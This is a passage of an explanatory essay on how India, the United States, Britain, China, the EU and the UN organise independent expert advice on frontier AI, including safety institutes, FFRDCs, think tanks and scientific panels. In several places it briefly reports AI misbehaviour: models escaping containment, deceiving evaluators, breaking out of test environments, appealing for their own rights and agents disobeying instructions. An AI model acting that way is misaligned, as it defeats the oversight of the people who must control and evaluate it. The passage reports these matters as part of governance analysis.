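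India's scheme spreads the work further. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 as a hub with partner institutions. The hub is part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, and universities and other research bodies carry out projects with it. This suits a country with many languages and very different local conditions. A team in Chennai can test how well a model's safeguards work in Tamil, and one in Guwahati can do the same for Assamese.

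The funding is modest relative to the institute's design. The cabinet set aside about 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) over five years when it approved the Mission in March 2024. Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the programme that includes the institute, received 20.46 crore, or about 0.2% of the total. Because the partners already pay their professors' salaries, a small grant can support more work than it would in a new agency. But it will not buy much computing power or keep engineers who have offers from AI companies.

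A network also makes it harder to get access to unreleased models, because a company has to trust the staff and computer security of a dozen partners instead of one institute. India could keep the sensitive tests at the hub and give the partners only public models, but the hub would then need the strong technical staff that the network was meant to make unnecessary.

### The American contract for a special relationship

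The United States has a much older way of giving people employed outside the government access to its secrets. A *federally funded research and development centre* (FFRDC) works long-term for a government agency under contract, but a university, non-profit or company runs it. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, are FFRDCs, so many of their scientists with security clearance are not civil servants.

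The rules come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for American government purchasing. Donald Trump ordered an overhaul of the regulation in April 2025, and agencies have since been adopting shorter text, so the wording that applies to a centre can depend on which agency sponsors it. Section 35.017 of the codified regulation describes how FFRDCs work.

An agency may sponsor a centre only for a special long-term need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. The agency and the operator then sign a renewable *sponsoring agreement* of up to five years. It sets out the centre's mission, how the parties would wind up the relationship, and whether the centre may work for anyone else. A government that designates a university for AI research could copy most of this, especially the terms for ending the arrangement.

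Because the centre sees things that ordinary contractors do not, including companies' confidential data, it accepts unusual limits. It must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for ordinary federal contracts. A frontier AI company would want similar limits before handing over an unreleased model, because they would prevent the testers from using what they learned to sell a rival service.

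Before each renewal, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the job, what the centre costs, and whether it has remained objective and independent. The review is weaker because the sponsor conducts it. An agency that has relied on the same analysts for decades is reluctant to conclude that it no longer needs them, and one that dislikes their conclusions can call them expensive. An outside reviewer would be a better judge of independence, since the sponsor is the party most likely to threaten it.

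The national laboratories have already used this position to work on frontier AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether the company's models could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. In 2025 the two organizations described a filter, built with help from the laboratories, that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The work shows that a government can bring classified knowledge to model evaluation without hiring every tester as a civil servant.

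RAND, a non-profit research organisation based in California, has several sources of money, so it would still have income if a sponsor that disliked a report withdrew its funding. It runs federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. The rules allow an FFRDC to be a separate unit of a larger organisation, so RAND can also take grants from foundations and contracts from other clients for work outside the centres.

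Philanthropic funding can also raise suspicions about an institution's independence. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, for work on subjects including AI and biosecurity. RAND staff also advised on President Biden's executive order on AI that year. After Politico reported the connection, critics argued that a donor worried about catastrophic risks had gained a way to influence government policy through an institution that officials regarded as neutral. RAND defended the independence of its research.

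One of RAND's best-known results on the subject offers some evidence that it is independent of its donors. In January 2024 its researchers published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. Experts judged the plans, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. That result did little to support the concerns of a donor that feared such uses of AI. However, a single study cannot rule out donor influence, and a funder usually has more influence over which questions researchers ask than over the answers. The finding also concerned the models of 2023, which were far weaker than current ones.

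### The Alan Turing Institute and its main funder

Britain's Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, has been a hard test of the claim that a separate employer protects judgement. Five universities and a government research council founded it in 2015 as a charity with its own trustees. The government is still its main funder, and in 2024 the research council committed £100 million to it over five years. On paper, its board, legal identity and several years of secure funding bring it close to the ideal of an arm's-length body.

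In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of trustees. He wanted defence and national security to become the core of the institute's work, with closer ties to the military and the intelligence agencies. He suggested the leadership should reflect the new focus and asked the trustees to consider whether the executive team had the right background. The institute would keep its funding for the time being, but the government could review the longer-term arrangement the following year.

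As an elected minister, Kyle was entitled to ask what a national institute is for, and his reasons deserve consideration. The government had just published a defence review that put new technology at the centre of military planning, and he wanted Britain to have AI capabilities that did not depend on other countries. The institute already did some defence research. It had also been criticised for years, partly for being slow to take up large language models, and the government argued that taxpayers should get better value from it.

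British law gives researchers some protection from ministers. Under the Haldane principle, which has had a statutory form since 2017, experts should choose between individual research proposals based on their quality, but ministers can still set broad priorities. Kyle asked for a different institution, not for the rejection of a particular study, and the principle hardly covers such a request.

The institute moved in the direction Kyle wanted, promising to do more work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities while continuing some research on health and the environment. In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, about the institute's governance and warned that it could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced on 4 September that she would step down. Kyle moved to another ministry the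 next day, but the institute kept its new direction after he left.

The institute had begun its own reorganisation, with fewer projects and possible redundancies, well before the minister wrote his letter. In December 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership, and Innes might have left anyway. But the minister can fairly be held responsible for the emphasis on defence and for the timing, because the trustees had to settle the institute's future while its main funder was raising the possibility of a review.

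No minister is known to have suppressed a Turing study in this dispute. A separate employer may well protect a researcher who has already reached an awkward conclusion, but it gives much less protection to new projects on subjects the funder no longer wants.

### Why money can do the work of an order

Core funding can leave an institution less free when nearly all of it comes from one source. Suppose an institute spends £50 million a year, of which £20 million is core funding from the government and £30 million is for named projects. The institute can't use the project money for much else, so it relies on core funding to pay for the finance office, shared computers and the salaries of good researchers between grants. If the government withdrew half of its core funding, the managers would have to find £10 million from donors, most of whom would rather fund a named project than running costs.

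A minister who understands this can influence an institute without threatening anyone, by mentioning that he will review its grant next year and that he cares about defence. The trustees have a legal duty to look after the charity, so they must take the remark seriously even if they disagree with him. They may appoint a director who gets on with the military and who fills the next five vacancies with defence specialists. In response, researchers who work on the social effects of AI start applying elsewhere. After three years the institute has changed, although it made each decision itself and nobody ordered the change.

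A frontier AI institute that has just lost its specialists in employment or civil liberties is likely to produce fewer findings on those subjects, and ministers may take the missing evidence as a sign that there is little to worry about. There would be no report to leak, just as there is none when AISI's researchers never start a study.

Governments could weaken the effect without giving up control of public money. If they gave two or three years' notice before ending a grant, trustees would have time to look for other funders before they had to give in. Having several funders would also help, provided they did not all answer to the same ministry. Ministers could also publish requests like Kyle's when they make them, so that Parliament and the staff could debate them before the trustees decide.

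It is often simplest to buy the new work separately. Kyle could have offered the institute a defence contract on top of its existing grant, with separate staff and secure rooms. This would have cost more, and a minister short of money might reasonably prefer to redirect existing funding. But that would take the institute away from other work, and the minister should tell the public which research he is willing to lose.

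## The case for expertise under close political direction

Kyle could only ask the Turing Institute's trustees to change its direction. In China, the Communist Party claims the right to steer what policy researchers work on, and its officials argue that this produces better advice because advisers serve best when they share the leadership's goals and know its plans. Other governments direct their experts too, as the White House does with the US centre, but China has set out its reasons and rules in unusual detail.

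The main text is *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics*, a guidance document that the general offices of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued jointly in January 2015. DigiChina (2015), a project at Stanford University, provides an English translation. The offices defined a think tank as a non-profit body whose purpose is to serve Party and government decisions, and made "Party management of think tanks" a basic principle.

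Xi Jinping complained that Chinese think tanks lacked international reputation and influence, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). Officials also listed domestic weaknesses, including too little good research and no settled procedure for consulting think tanks. Li (2015), who headed the State Council's Development Research Center (DRC), presented think tanks as part of China's soft power, its ability to attract and persuade other countries. Chinese institutes therefore need to impress foreign audiences as well as advise China's leaders.

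The first practical argument for political direction is that it makes research more relevant to government decisions. An outside researcher who studies AI regulation has to guess which decisions are coming, and may answer a question that ministers have already settled. Under the 2015 guidance, government policy offices should regularly publish what they need to know, then commission the work by tender, purchase or direct assignment. Under the same guidance, think tank experts should also take temporary posts in Party and government departments. A researcher who has worked in a ministry knows which options officials have rejected, and why.

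The other argument is that advisers who stay quiet in public may be able to speak more frankly in private, because a leader can tolerate harsh criticism more easily in a confidential report than in a newspaper. The guidance tells think tanks to do "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline", meaning that they may study anything but must be careful about what they say in public. British civil servants work under a similar arrangement. However, few people outside the leadership can check whether the private advice was frank or right.

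Sharing the leadership's goals also helps an adviser improve a policy more than it helps her question it. If leaders want AI in every factory, an adviser who agrees can tell them which factories are not ready and which models are unsafe for factory use, but she is less likely to ask whether the plan should go more slowly.

### High-end status and the money that comes with it

The guidance set a target of 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks. Chinese Social Sciences Net (2015) reported that a Party leadership group on reform approved a pilot plan on 9 November 2015, and that the pilot began on 1 December with a conference in Beijing. The plan gave priority to institutions with good foundations and a clear specialism, according to Guangming Daily's review of Chinese think tanks in 2015. These criteria favoured institutions that the state already knew. The guidance named the DRC among the institutions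 that should go first, and the DRC welcomed it (DRC, 2015).

Wu Xiaohua, a vice-president of the state planning commission's research academy, explained how the pilot works in a 2021 article on think tanks for popular science. The Party's Central Propaganda Department leads it, and the national planning office for the social sciences runs it day to day. A council discusses policy for the pilot and evaluates the members. The central budget funds it through the National Social Science Fund. The first group had 25 members, or 24 after two merged in 2018. The Propaganda Department announced five more in March 2020, after a Party commission approved them. Eight of the 29 were at universities.

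High-end status is a form of designation with an unusual sponsor, the Propaganda Department. The department oversees ideology and the media, so it can probably judge an institute's politics more easily than its technical work. A ministry of science would find the technical work easier to judge.

The financial rules are looser than the political ones. High-end think tanks may spend their special funds on salaries and bonuses, and no category of spending has a percentage cap. The rules prohibit certain uses of the money and leave the rest to the institute. Wu considered this a breakthrough because it gave managers more control over their organisations.

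Beijing's city government runs a local version of the scheme, and two universities' rules show how the money reaches researchers. Under Peking University's rules of December 2018, the city's federation of social sciences passes funds to the university's think tank. The think tank can spend them on research commissioned by the city's council, on topics it chooses itself, and on hiring, bonuses and foreign exchanges. Capital University of Economics and Business (2018) receives its grant from the council each year and adjusts spending according to performance. Its managers must also seek stable support from several sources, which would have helped the Turing Institute too.

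### Topics, internal reports and ministries' own institutes

In January 2026, researchers could bid to study topics from a tender list on the decisions of the Fourth Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The first topic was the "major achievements" of China's development under the five-year plan that had just ended, which assumes a favorable conclusion. Another topic was how to strengthen the legal system and ethical standards for governing AI. A scholar who won that contract could recommend compulsory tests for frontier models or argue that existing law was enough. Political direction can therefore leave room for real disagreement, but how much depends on the topic.

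The results often stay secret, because under the guidance a think tank needs permission to openly publish work that the Party or government has commissioned or that involves national security. According to War on the Rocks, an American security publication, Chinese scholars also influence policy by briefing the Politburo (the Party's top leadership body), serving on secondment in diplomatic missions, using personal connections and submitting internal reports.

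An internal report is usually short. The researcher's institute edits it and sends it to a ministry or a central Party office, whose staff decide which reports go further. A leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it, which can lead officials to work on the proposal. Institutes value these comments as proof of influence, so a researcher has reason to choose topics that leaders already care about.

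Ministries also have their own institutes. Wu's academy serves the planning commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has at least two institutes that work on AI. Under the guidance, such bodies were to strengthen their services to decision-makers. Several ministries can therefore send leaders competing advice, which makes up for some of the missing public debate. But each institute works for a ministry with interests to protect, and competition between institutes will not expose an assumption they all share with the leadership.

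### The bodies that matter for frontier AI

China had no official AI safety institute in 2024, but several organisations with government links already did similar work. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified the most promising ones for foreign institutes to approach.

For model evaluation, the study pointed to two bodies that answer to different authorities. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. Its Fangsheng testing platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of the platform's benchmarks also appears to check whether a model produces appeals for its own rights, which is related to the worry that AI systems could escape human control. CAICT influences companies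 through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group that the ministry guides.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution whose main purpose is to advance Chinese AI. Its researchers built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A laboratory that also develops AI can test models with great technical skill, but it has a stake in the industry's success.

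TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that has written most of the country's binding AI rules (Sheehan, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). Companies need its technical standards to know which tests the rules require. At first, most of those tests concerned "content security", which means keeping models from producing politically unwelcome text. The committee has since set up a working group on AI safety and security, WG9, which Sheehan expects to become important in how the state handles frontier risks.

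Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy research and diplomacy. It runs a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts and takes part in unofficial talks between countries. IAPS also recommended the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed developer. BAAI helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about extreme risks.

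### How China built its own safety institute

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. It draws on interviews with dozens of people and on hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It follows a small group of scholars who were close enough to government to be heard and well enough known abroad to learn what other countries were doing.

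Xue Lan, who leads I-AIIG, advises the State Council. In 2021 he chaired an expert body under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including that it should always remain under human control. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao warned that humans could be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a security centre at Tsinghua that has held long-running talks with American think tanks.

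The British and American institutes, founded in November 2023, gave this group a model to copy. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. The next month, the Party's Third Plenum set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety. The decision did not specify which risks the goal referred to, but some experts took it as a sign that they might have the leadership's support.

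Foreign pressure also contributed. The Biden administration was planning the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes for November 2024. According to Sheehan, Chinese officials did not want to be left out, and foreign contacts told them that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Leading scholars used this opportunity to press their case.

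Government departments then competed for control of the new body, and research organisations sought to be chosen for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a safety network in June 2024 and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed the United Nations a slide about a Chinese research network comparable to a safety institute. Months passed without an official announcement, and China missed the November meeting.

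The government chose an association of existing organisations over a single winner. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its first public appearance in February 2025, at an event beside the Paris AI summit that I-AIIG hosted with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another industry ministry body, is a more surprising member because it has done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or speak for economic development alongside the safety experts.

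The association's name shows the same balance. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order, so foreign safety institutes could recognise a counterpart and officials at home could see that economic growth came first.

Fu announced at the Paris summit that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes, and wrote in the South China Morning Post that it had government support. She was its most visible champion, although its website did not mention her. In the article, she also defended open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release, against the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. She therefore combined her safety message with a defence of Chinese industry, and an adviser who shared the leadership's goals could offer both sincerely.

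The text that the association presented in Paris went further than many governments had. It called for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with safety institutes sharing their methods. Accepting a role for the institutes was a change, because China usually prefers to work through the UN.

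### What the association does, and the talks with Washington

Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain had founded AISI with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its members, not the association itself, tested models.

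A body like this can still be useful. Foreign officials who want to compare safety tests have one place to start, and the members keep their own staff and duties. The scholars may get more attention from leaders at home by speaking for China abroad. The leadership gained a place in the discussion without imposing new duties on Chinese companies.

A year later the association's standing in the bureaucracy was somewhat clearer. CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but people told Sheehan that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency that coordinates AI policy. He still could not tell whether it had any power beyond that of its members. CnAISDA was well suited to talking to Americans, but Sheehan observed that the Chinese organisations best able to do this often have little power, while the powerful ones often have little experience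 with foreigners.

The 2026 talks with the United States have run mainly through officials. After Trump and Xi met in May, Sheehan suggested that the planning commission or the foreign ministry would probably lead for China, with the internet regulator handling discussions of model testing. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an AI dialogue after meeting He Lifeng, the vice premier for economic affairs, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. China's foreign ministry called the new channel an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The American side expected the first full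 talks in November.

CnAISDA's experts are more likely to support such talks than to lead them. Bessent wanted to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Several CnAISDA members have run tests or convened scientists on these subjects. They could prepare technical papers for the officials or meet American researchers separately. One obstacle is that the United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations.

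### What surveys find about influence

The CnAISDA story suggests that personal connections matter a great deal. Xufeng Zhu, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, tested one version of this idea by studying whether think tanks across China gain from the "revolving door", the movement of people between government jobs and think tanks, which many observers consider essential to success in Washington. His paper, *Does "Revolving Door" Matter?*, describes China as a "politically-embedded knowledge regime", in which political power works through the administrative and personal ties between officials and their advisers.

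Zhu used a nationwide survey and statistical models that accounted for other differences between the think tanks and between their heads. According to his conference abstract, the revolving door made no measurable contribution to a think tank's influence or funding. It also had a significantly negative effect on personal networks, which Zhu considers very important for gaining influence. He reached the same result when he checked it with propensity score matching, which compared people who had moved between sectors with otherwise similar people who had not. He repeated the findings in *Think tanks in politically embedded knowledge regimes*, where he warned that American experience may not apply in countries with a different system.

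This raises doubts about the 2015 guidance, which encourages such moves. One explanation is that a Chinese think tank gets its access from its formal position. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research, also stresses administrative links and closeness to officials as sources of influence in its summary of Zhu's earlier framework. A ministry's institute can reach the minister no matter who runs it, so a former official may add little.

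Matching can only remove differences that a researcher has measured. If ministries tend to move officials to think tanks when their careers are in decline, the revolving door will look less useful than it would be for someone who left at her peak. The survey also covers think tanks in general, so it provides little evidence about exceptional people such as Fu. It measures influence, so it cannot show whether leaders who listened to a think tank made better decisions.

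### How much political direction allows

Critics argue that political direction narrows what Chinese experts may say. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that under Xi the authorities have called for active support of official policy while restricting critical debate and organisational independence. Most Chinese think tanks are public bodies, though the government controls some more directly than others.

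The application form for the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' database of think tanks, *AMI智库入库申报书* (2025), includes a pledge that the applicant has had no major problem with public opinion or "ideological security" since its founding. A director who expects to sign this pledge has a reason to stop a colleague from causing a public argument, even if the research itself is acceptable.

Frontier risk has nevertheless moved up the official agenda. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments through the industry alliance that CAICT helps to lead, a domestic version of the Seoul summit commitments. Singer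 and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced the leadership, but they do not claim to have proved it. Chinese leaders could also have become worried because Chinese models were improving quickly, or because other governments were discussing the same dangers.

TC260's documents show how expert concerns disappeared from one official text and returned in others. An early draft of its standard for testing generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. IAPS found that when officials began to turn that standard into a more authoritative national one, their first draft left those risks out. But in 2025, TC260 and the national cybersecurity response centre published a broader safety framework that paid significant attention to loss of human control, and Sheehan reports that it now guides new technical standards. By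 September 2026, version 3.0 named models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

These successes may be partly due to the subject. A warning that humans could lose control of AI suits a government that values order, and experts can give it without blaming any official. A study of how political censorship makes models less truthful would be much harder to publish, because the regulator requires the censorship. Chinese experts' apparent freedom to discuss rogue AI is therefore weak evidence that they could discuss the state's own use of AI as freely.

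Most of the gains are also in guidance rather than binding rules. TC260's latest framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it does not give independent evaluators a legal right to observe those checks. Binding rules let Chinese regulators inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public. Stricter rules would impose costs on companies that the leadership wants to grow. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found a leading Chinese model too dangerous to release, its researchers could probably get a report to a senior official, but the public might never learn what they advised.

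## The case for independent panels and shared reference reports

A researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory who publicly attacked China's AI policy would be attacking her employer's main backer. Governments can keep experts out of that position by asking people with jobs elsewhere to advise part-time for a fixed term. A minister embarrassed by a panel member can usually do little more than decline to reappoint her. She also has less reason to please him, because her career is unlikely to depend on the panel seat.

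Panels are also useful when governments distrust one another. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an American agency's account of what frontier models can do, and American officials would be equally wary of a Chinese account. If scientists from both countries sign the same report and cite published evidence, diplomats can discuss policy without first having to settle the facts. Such a report tends to be more cautious than its boldest author would like, but it is harder to dismiss as one person's preoccupation.

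### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union has tied its Scientific Panel directly to enforcement of the AI Act, under which the panel helps the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission selects members through an open call and appoints them in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60, the most that the regulation allows.

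At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have one to three experts, provided that it has a qualified candidate and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, blamed pressure from member states for these quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for frontier AI. He wanted specialists, especially people who test models independently of the companies that build them.

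The quotas have probably done less harm than Zenner feared. The European Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU states, but the rules are based on nationality, not on where members work. Two of the three Italians teach at Oxford and Cambridge, as La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea Che ricaduta sulla scuola?* pointed out. The list also includes the kind of tester he had in mind, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which both examine frontier models.

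Panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. It is less clear how these rules apply to professional testers. Apollo Research, for example, has tested OpenAI's models before release, and a working relationship like that can affect an expert's independence even if the expert has no personal contract with the company. The published declarations at least let outsiders look for such ties.

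The rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members, names the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss an expert who breaches the rules on independence or confidentiality. Its AI Office and Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members may not take instructions from anyone, including officials, but the Commission chooses the rapporteur (the lead author) and two contributors for each task.

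### How an alert works

The panel's most unusual power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a legal class that carries extra duties. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

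Suppose a member suspects that a new model lets amateurs break into hospital networks. She can start preparing an alert without asking the Commission, and she may be able to gather enough evidence by testing the public version. But if she needs the company's internal test results, only an appointed rapporteur can ask for them, with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents, but only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them.

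The panel then votes, and an alert needs a simple majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes. If the strongest evidence is confidential, most members will have to rely on the two or three colleagues who have seen it. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to process it, although it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. It must evaluate the alert and decide whether to act. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures such as withdrawing the model from the market. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

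The Commission therefore must consider an alert but does not have to act on the risk. Article 90 of the Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, even though the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents. Requiring the office to publish a short explanation for each closure would make a warning harder to ignore.

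Members also get paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests. An expert who prepares an alert on her own initiative does so without pay, which is an odd incentive for the panel's most independent function.

The Commission had not announced any qualified alerts by the end of November 2026, and the panel had instead contributed through ordinary advice. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office asked some companies about security, outside testing and how they monitored models already on the market.

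On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Its members then supplied questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. An alert about those cases would have told her little new, but people who understand AI agents can still write questions that are harder for a company to evade.

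An alert about an unreleased model could also run into a legal dispute. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that view, the panel might have no formal way to warn about a model that was likely to escape until it had done so.

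### The Advisory Forum speaks for interests

The Commission appointed a second body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day in June 2026. It has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. The standards organisations and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times.

Company staff can sit on the Forum because its purpose is to bring competing interests together. In November the members elected one co-chair from a Portuguese data analytics firm to represent commercial views and another from a digital rights organisation to represent non-commercial views. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that they discussed AI companions and AI agents at that meeting. The Forum covers more subjects than the Scientific Panel, including standards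 and the practical difficulties of applying the Act, but it can't issue qualified alerts.

Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because a start-up may know better than any professor what a new rule will cost, but its employees should not vote on whether a competitor's model is dangerous. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the Forum mainly adds legitimacy, while the panel mainly adds credibility.

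### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 in August 2025 to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed a list to the Assembly.

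The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, as Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) noted. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The country whose companies build most of the leading models had rejected the panel before it wrote anything, although the panel includes two American and two Chinese members.

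The United Nations' scientific panel on AI draws its members from a far wider range of countries than the early IPCC did. They come from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, few of which could test a frontier model themselves. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models.

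That first report appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for a UN dialogue on AI governance. It described large benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and harms that had already occurred, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It found that capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing the risks. It also found that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence was accumulating of agents that did not. The report estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

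The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", similar to the choice CFG posed between gathering information and acting early. The panel doesn't tell governments how to resolve it, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The panel's co-chairs spoke more freely at the launch. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) published with the report, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, said that humanity would fail to realise AI's benefits if the world stayed on its current path. She may be right, but a government that wants to dismiss the panel as political will find it easier to quote her than to dispute the scientific findings.

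The panel had full discretion over its text, and its members agreed to a broad consensus without endorsing every point. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports line by line. That procedure is slow and lets reluctant governments weaken the wording, but they cannot easily disown a summary that their own delegates approved. The UN's AI panel can write faster and more bluntly, but governments can ignore its work more easily.

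### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known reference report on frontier AI began outside the UN. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 Bletchley summit to review the state of the science, and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of an expert advisory panel that comments on the drafts. Bengio and the independent writers have the final say over the content. AISI provides the secretariat, so Britain pays for much of the organisation and employs the people who run it. A host could try to influence a report through its choice of staff or its timetable, but it would have to do so in view of advisers from other governments, who would have good reason to watch for it.

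More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026 before a summit in New Delhi. Its backers included Britain, China and the EU, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to support it. The writers did not need American approval, so they could publish without changing their findings. But losing American support weakened one of the main arguments for a shared report, that it lets rivals start from the same facts. American and Chinese officials can still both read the report, but American negotiators are no longer bound, even politically, to treat it as common ground.

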